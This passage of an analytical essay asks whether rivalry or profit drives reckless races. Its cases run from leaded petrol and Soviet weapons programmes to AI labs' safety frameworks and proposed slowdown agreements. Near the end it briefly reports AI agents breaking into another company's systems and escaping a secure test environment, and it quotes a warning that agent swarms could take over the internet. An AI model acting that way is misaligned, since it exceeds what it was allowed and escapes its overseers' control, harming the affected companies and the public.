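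Rivalry did play a part at the beginning. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat the work "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over "possible competition". Fear of competitors may therefore help to explain why the factories opened before they were safe and so many workers died in 1924, but it doesn't explain the following fifty years. More competition might even have helped drivers then, since Sun Oil, the one leading oil company without a licence, had been selling high-octane petrol made without lead.

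The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison. It introduced leaded petrol in the 1940s and in 1956 banned its sale in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and several other cities and resort areas, though drivers in much of the country went on using it. The United States began to reduce lead nationally only in the 1970s. The Soviet government's reasons are unclear, but having no shareholders may have made it easier to act.

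In the United States, leaded petrol lost its protection when the car industry's interests changed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in several exhaust gases. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, wanted to meet the target with catalytic converters, and lead ruins them. Ethyl sued to stop the new limits on lead and won in 1974, but lost before the full appeals court in 1976. The average level of lead in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Our World in Data dates the first complete national ban on leaded petrol to 1986, in Japan, and the last to 2021, in Algeria.

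A single private car inspector in a Chilean town behaved fairly well, while Ethyl, a single private supplier of lead, did a great deal of harm. The inspector earns the same fee whether a car passes or fails, and so has a reason to cheat only if drivers can go elsewhere. Ethyl profited from selling the poison itself. Removing rivals therefore works when the harm is a way of beating them, but not when people will pay for the harmful product anyway.

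Competitors can also do harm by cooperating. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, by Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, studies three German carmakers that agreed to make the emissions controls on their diesel cars less effective. Diesel cars carry a tank of fluid that cleans the exhaust, and smaller tanks left more room in the boot. A carmaker that did this alone would have stood out and faced a higher expected penalty. By acting together, the three made punishment less likely. Buyers got cheaper cars with more luggage space, but the extra pollution left society as a whole between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion worse off. The three still competed for customers, so this isn't a case of profit without rivalry. But they coordinated on emissions controls, as the fish farm owners should have coordinated on pollution, and their coordination harmed other people.

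### Soviet races without owners

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum cited Soviet nuclear and biological weapons against Lovely, and was right that these programmes had no capitalists. They had no private owners or shareholders, and the programmes were at least as reckless as anything in the upper half of the table.

Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. It made the plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex it had built in the Urals. In 1949 the workers at Mayak's first reactor received an average radiation dose of nearly one sievert, more than forty times today's usual yearly limit. Between 1949 and 1956 the complex poured about 76 million cubic metres of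 radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages with drinking water. About 28,000 people lived along it. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded because its cooling had failed, and the authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people.

The managers knew that radiation was dangerous, but they took these risks because they thought it was unsafe for the country to wait while only the Americans had the bomb. The Americans hurried for similar reasons at their plutonium works in Hanford, Washington, and released large amounts of radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. During the war DuPont ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so the firm that profited so well from lead made almost nothing from it. The Soviet plant was much dirtier. Rivalry can explain why both countries hurried, but the difference in pollution probably had more to do with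 the Soviet dictatorship, under which villagers could neither find out what was in the river nor complain about it.

By 1960 the race had moved to missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads for its first intercontinental missile, which took many hours to prepare. The new R-16 used fuels that could stay in the rocket longer, but they were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the rocket forces, wanted a first flight before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November.

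On 23 October, with the rocket fuelled on its pad at Baikonur, engineers discovered a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks and take the rocket away for repair, but that would have meant missing the date. Instead the crew worked on the fuelled rocket through the next day, while Nedelin sat nearby to encourage them. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switching device without realising that it would send a signal to the second-stage engine. The engine fired into the full tanks below. Most counts of the dead, who included Nedelin, range from 74 to 126. The government announced that he had been killed in a plane crash, and kept the real story secret until 1989.

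The Americans gave Nedelin a reason to want the missile, but not by 7 November, since a delay of a few weeks would have made no difference to the military balance. The date mattered to people inside the Soviet system, where the R-16's designer, Mikhail Yangel, was competing with the more famous Sergei Korolev to build the next generation of missiles, and everyone hoped to please the leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The disaster is therefore good evidence that officials can be as impatient as investors, but weaker evidence about what a foreign rival forces a country to do.

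The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States had stopped. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them. The following year, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, to develop new ones. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The government blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

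Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found nothing there. If he is right about his colleagues, people can stay in a race after their rival has left it. In Katzke and Futerman's terms this was a trust dilemma, because each side was better off without the weapons as long as it believed the other had none, and the treaty included no inspections that could have supported that belief. The Soviet program also had motives besides fear. Leading Soviet biologists had told the government that weapons research would help the country catch up in genetics, and the research brought them money and laboratories they couldn't easily have got otherwise.

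### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, on the border between Soviet Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. It covered about 68,000 square kilometres, and fishermen took more than 40,000 tonnes of fish from it in a good year. Two rivers fed it through the desert, and Soviet planners extended the irrigation canals to use their water for cotton. Many of the canals were unlined ditches that lost a large share of the water. In some years during the 1980s almost no water reached the lake. By 1990 it had lost nearly half its area and was about three times as salty as before. Commercial fishing had ended, and the wind carried salt and farm chemicals from the dry bed onto nearby towns.

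Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink, as scientists had forecast, and some of those scientists argued that irrigated cotton was worth far more than fish. The planners had no competitor who would have taken over the lake, or the country, if they had grown less cotton. Nobody was legally making a private profit either.

There was still a target to meet. Moscow told each republic how much cotton to deliver, and officials' careers depended on the figures they reported. Those in Uzbekistan planted more, sent schoolchildren to pick, and eventually falsified the figures. Investigators who examined the republic's records in the 1980s found that the state had paid for millions of tonnes of cotton that didn't exist. The plan didn't account for the fish, the climate or the health of the people on the shore, much as Boeree says that profit doesn't account for a polluted river. A planned economy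 can therefore be a misaligned optimiser too. This case should worry people who hope to fix the market's failings by giving a ministry an equally narrow goal.

Critics of capitalism can reply that trade and rivalry both played some part. Cotton exports earned foreign currency, and cotton was also a raw material for explosives. The Russian Empire had begun growing it on a large scale in Central Asia partly to end its mills' dependence on American supplies. These motives explain why Moscow wanted cotton, but not why it kept the targets so high when half the water was soaking into the sand.

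### How far the Soviet cases can be trusted

The most serious objection to the lower half of the table is that the Soviet Union's races may not have been independent of capitalism. The Soviet Union built its bomb because a capitalist country had already built and used one. Without capitalist enemies, a socialist state might have had no reason to race.

Rivalry between communist states can help separate the effects of competition from those of profit. China and the Soviet Union were allies in the 1950s, and Soviet engineers helped the Chinese nuclear programme until Khrushchev withdrew them. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. In March 1969 the two countries' troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and Soviet officials then sounded out other governments about an attack on China's nuclear sites. In the following years the Soviet Union kept more than forty army divisions near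 the Chinese border. Neither side had capitalists who could have profited from this. Both also feared the United States, and China had started its programme because of American threats, so this case doesn't fully separate rivalry from capitalism either. But no capitalist state took part when the two countries threatened each other with nuclear war, and kings and city-states had arms races long before capitalist states existed.

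The objection is stronger if it is about speed. The Soviet Union was trying to keep up with a capitalist economy that was much richer and more inventive than its own. If market dependence made American technology advance faster, anyone who wanted to match it had to move faster too. This supports the view that capitalism intensifies rivalry more than it supports the view that capitalism is the root cause.

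The Aral Sea poses the opposite problem for someone who blames rivalry for everything. Soviet officials competed for promotion, so a defender of Alexander can say that rivalry caused that disaster too. In a sense it did, and Alexander's list includes officials and members of Congress. But people compete for promotion in every large organisation, including those that do no harm. If any office politics counts as the rivalry that causes disasters, no case could count against the theory.

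A more useful question is who could have stopped the competition. Moscow set the cotton targets and the rules for promotion, and it could have changed both without asking a foreign government or losing ground to one. It couldn't have ended the nuclear race alone, because it didn't control the United States. Nedelin's launch date, like the cotton targets, was something Moscow could have changed on its own, even though the missile was part of the nuclear race.

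These cases can't be used to estimate how often each combination goes wrong. They are famous because something terrible happened, and similar projects that did no such harm rarely get written about. To judge whether public owners are more careful than private ones on average, we would need a full list of comparable projects, good and bad. Only the studies of garages and labour standards come close to that, because they include the firms and countries that behaved well, but almost all of their evidence comes from profit-seeking economies.

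### A race that two governments agreed to limit

Even enemies with no authority over them can sometimes limit an arms race. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Researchers then began to find strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

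On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years about a complete ban but couldn't agree on inspection. Instruments of the time couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev was offering three. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned only tests that each side could detect from outside, by the radioactive dust that drifts across borders. They then finished the text in less than two weeks.

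The treaty didn't need an outside enforcer because cheating was easy to detect. If the American or Soviet government tested in the atmosphere, it would be caught within days, and its rival could then do the same. The US military insisted on staying ready to resume such tests at short notice, which made the threat of retaliation believable. There were also only three parties, and the fallout landed on their own citizens, so each government gained something from its own restraint as well as from the others'. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just frightened the American and Soviet leaders, who may also have hoped that a treaty would make it harder for other countries, above all China, to develop the bomb.

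Both sides and their weapons laboratories also gave up little under the agreement, because they could go on developing weapons underground, where they carried out more than a thousand further tests. In that respect the treaty resembles the Montreal Protocol, under which chemical firms could sell substitutes. The treaty protected people from most of the fallout, although France and China didn't sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did very little to slow the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

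The Soviet Union had a planned economy and the United States and Britain had market economies, but all three accepted the same limit in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty once each could see what the others were doing. Nine years later, they signed the ban on biological weapons, which required them to give up far more. Violations of that ban were harder to detect. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines, and unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere, it sends no dust across borders unless something goes wrong. The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost at once, and Western governments had no detailed account of its weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, a director in the Soviet agency Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989.

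## What AI companies and governments have done under competition

AI laboratories were rivals before any of them had much to sell. In May 2015, when Google's DeepMind was the leading laboratory, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

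OpenAI's founders thought a non-profit could be trusted with artificial general intelligence more than a for-profit company could, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

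OpenAI's founders feared one another as well as Google. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to create a dictatorship. They added that the terms Musk wanted would let him do the same. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

None of this was done for profit, but it led OpenAI to set up a for-profit company in 2019. Its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars' worth of computing power to stay at the front. The new company could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and reorganised the company, leaving the non-profit with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%.

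In Wood's terms, OpenAI became market-dependent by choice. It could have lived on donations if it had been content to come second, but it was determined to beat Google and needed more money than donors would give. For this company at least, the rivalry came before the need for profit, which counts against the idea that profit was the root of the race. The history does fit the idea that capitalism makes rivalry worse, because investors supplied far more money than donors had given and then expected a return.

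Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that rushing would be reckless, but that refusing to build AI at all would hold back cures and other benefits, or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Amodei wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the odds of a bad outcome depend on who builds AI and how, and rejects the view that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

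Altman has a similar fear about his competitors. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that he worries a few powerful companies will control AI, and suggests he had Amodei in mind.

In the race models, enmity is the fear of a worse winner. It can bring in new competitors as well as make existing ones careless. Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to win, and each would cause a disaster 20% of the time. A third joins with the same chance of winning as the others, but would cause a disaster only 5% of the time. If the other two don't react, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if they hurry in response and their own risk rises to 30%, the overall risk rises to about 22%. The founders of Anthropic may have been right about their own carefulness and still have made the race more dangerous. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so whether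 they did remains an open question.

The founders' public accounts also make them look good and help them recruit staff and raise money, so the private emails of 2015 and 2017 are better evidence of their motives than the essays.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published rules for testing new models and for the safeguards a dangerous one needs. All three now make some of their precautions depend on what other companies do.

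OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

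Google writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some precautions reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can already do. It reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

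For some dangers, one company's safeguards work only if its rivals have them too. Suppose three companies sell models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The terrorist needs only one of the models, so one company's safeguards achieve nothing unless the other two companies also have them. If safeguards cost each company 1 and preventing an attack is worth 5 to each, a company gains 4 by having safeguards if both rivals do, and loses 1 if either doesn't. This is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe for states, and a company that doubts its rivals will adopt safeguards has a reason to wait before adopting its own.

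The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each careless company adds a new danger. If one laboratory has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one will do so to 19%. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards among the factors Google considers when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but not among those for a model that could automate AI research. For both kinds of model, however, Google may treat its security against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. If every company used that test, the industry could settle at almost any level of security.

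Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

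The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

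| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it has such a model, or soon will, and that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
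| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first row closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. None of the three covers the situation people worry about most, in which a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

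Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change besides competition from rivals. First, tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company by itself. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable foreign intelligence services as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would still have faced the first and third problems.

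There is little sign that any of the clauses has been used. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Google's clause doesn't by itself require an announcement, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had used it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, criticizes it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

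Competition has nevertheless affected the promises themselves, since Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before any rival had forced it to choose. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke a commitment. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Both may be right, and together they explain why such a promise gives rivals so little reassurance. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and its own board approves them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse, but would still rather Anthropic were honest about its constraints.

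### When companies held back

AI companies have sometimes been much more careful than their most careless competitor, which wouldn't happen in a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. The public race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic survived its delay, which suggests that a company can sometimes wait without failing, but Anthropic's restraint didn't slow anyone else down.

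Companies have also copied one another's precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. So the race to the top has worked so far for precautions that a company can afford by itself, but Anthropic worries about more expensive ones.

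By late August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the break-in had been the subject of a published investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. A company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to want outsiders to examine such a failure. By late September, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and the company was pausing training for a second time, according to the headline of a related story shown in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports.

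A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause before one, and the estimate of the cost is OpenAI's own. Still, OpenAI paused without a guarantee that its rivals would too, which is hard to reconcile with A. Nobody's claim that competition leaves no choice at all.

### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The same month, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption so that laboratories could share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on output or prices.

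Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that preventing risks needed more time, and he called on the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. He used the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Downes doubts that Amodei's proposed measures would deal with that danger. He also quotes Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion needed.

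Amodei knew that an agreement to slow down might be illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising, like Amodei, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk and Hassabis also responded favourably. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver.

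Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that the public exchange on 12 September was itself an illegal agreement, because slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. They object to a private agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. They also don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that it could kill everybody if powerful companies controlled its safety through private deals.

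The lawsuit shows that the law may punish AI companies for making a pact. In the lake example, the law was the solution, because the owners had no way to punish Mike. But the legal risk to AI companies may be smaller than this argument suggests. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety.

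### How would anyone measure a limit?

An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure progress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on 22 November the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model, before the later stages of its training, predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss, and a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on company code that it has kept out of their training.

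Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree not to go below a certain number until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

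Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes evolving limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also warned that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

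The Rupture Brief summarises Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December, which gave the company's own figures and raised two objections. The first was that each laboratory tests its models on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. The second was that a limit on perplexity would leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for outputs that score well. GPT-4o and o1, two earlier OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's index of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI gave o1 much more reinforcement learning. If laboratories could no longer improve the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

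The 1963 test-ban treaty similarly pushed nuclear tests underground, but each side could at least check the other's compliance from outside. OpenAI's two proposals include no outside inspector, so each laboratory would report on its own filter. Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the laboratories, which would help if they could also see the later training and didn't depend on the companies for their next job.

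### An escape from a trap, or a cartel?

In these events, the companies may be trying to escape a multipolar trap by seeking a rule that binds everyone, much as the Staffordshire potters did. Or they may be forming a cartel, an agreement among sellers to compete less and keep more money.

An arms race in spending is a trap for the companies even if AI is perfectly safe. Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion a year and spend $45 billion of it on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. Each has $5 billion left. If they agreed to halve their spending, each would have $27.5 billion left. They would want that agreement whether or not they feared AI, so wanting it is very weak evidence that they do.

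The writer Cory Doctorow makes the strongest case for the cartel reading in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He argues that the leading companies lose money on every customer, and that they would be in trouble even if they didn't, because customers can easily switch from one chatbot to another. He says many of OpenAI's best customers left for Anthropic almost overnight after a major update to Claude, and makers of AI gadgets told him they could change supplier with a click. A company that has just spent heavily on a model therefore has to start paying for the next one before it can earn the money back.

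Doctorow compares this to a railway company finishing its line just as a rival opens a faster one alongside it. The AI companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but he says the agreement would be illegal and customers could switch to Chinese models that they can run on their own computers. He estimates that these models are only four months behind the American ones. He argues that a scare about superintelligence would remove both obstacles, because the government would have to permit the agreement and could ban the Chinese models.

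He supports this with examples from the technology industry's history. Google has paid Apple more than $20 billion a year under a deal that he thinks keeps Apple out of the search market. Large technology companies also secretly promised not to recruit one another's engineers. That example is solid because Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over it. A third example, an alleged deal between Google and Facebook over online advertising, is weaker because a federal judge dismissed that claim in 2022.

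Others share Doctorow's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to hold safety talks. Trump administration officials called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from newcomers.

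The best reply to Doctorow is that a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. People with nothing to gain from a cartel gave the same warning years before there was an AI industry to protect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for example, published their model of a reckless race in 2013. Doctorow also calls the models word-guessing programs, but that description no longer explains much about systems that solve open problems in mathematics and break into other companies' computers. And the cartel plan he describes has not worked, because the government that would have to permit it suspects the companies of the same motive he does.

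These replies don't refute his argument about money. It explains why the companies might prefer a private agreement to a law, and why a slowdown would attract investors as well as people who fear extinction. It also gives a way to tell the two readings apart. Companies that mainly want safety should accept outside inspectors, let any newcomer that meets the same standard join the market, and let a public body set the pace, while companies that mainly want a cartel should resist all three. So far the evidence is mixed. Amodei and Altman have both promised access for outside evaluators, but OpenAI's proposals leave the laboratories to measure themselves.

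The companies' statements about their rivals can't show how much rivalry constrains them. A company can say "our competitors would do it anyway" to excuse a release it wanted for its own reasons, or to support a request for an exemption. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as keeping Claude off the market in 2022 or pausing training in 2026, are better evidence. Even these can't separate the effects of profit from those of rivalry, because every one of these laboratories has both close rivals and investors or shareholders to satisfy, and none is a public laboratory that could serve as a comparison.

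### Washington and Beijing

Governments don't have shareholders, but the US government has talked about AI in much the same way as the companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration's AI plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*. Industry lobbying may explain part of this, as Rendall and colleagues suspect. But officials can fear China without being lobbied, and American presidents of both parties have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

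The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

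A channel for incidents could be useful, because a government that quickly learns an attack was an accident is less likely to retaliate. But neither side has made a concession that the other could verify, so these talks are closer to the discussions that preceded the test-ban treaty than to the treaty.

China's AI industry isn't a clean test of AI without capitalism. The Communist Party can direct companies far more than Washington can, but most of the leading Chinese AI companies are private and compete for customers. In May 2024, after a small laboratory called DeepSeek launched a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. These companies seem to face much the same pressure as American ones, and market dependence explains it equally well in both countries.

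DeepSeek itself fits that explanation less well. It belonged to a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that it had no immediate plans to raise outside money. He said the company had never been short of money and that its problem was American restrictions on chips. DeepSeek then let anyone download its best models for free. With a rich and patient owner, it had joined the race without much pressure to earn a return, so ambition and national rivalry can apparently take the place of pressure from investors, at least for a while.

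The Chinese state can slow companies down when it wants to. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security review and register before they offer a chatbot to the public. The reviews are largely about political content, and they bind all domestic competitors equally. Amodei wants this sort of rule for catastrophic risks. Competition with the United States did not prevent China from imposing it, because Beijing cared more about censorship than about a few months' delay.

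China's planners face pressures of their own. Local governments rushed to build data centres after Beijing made AI a priority, and in March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity stood idle. That July, Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A month later, the central government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Like the Soviet targets for cotton, this one gives officials a number to meet, and the number of people using AI is much easier to measure than its safety.
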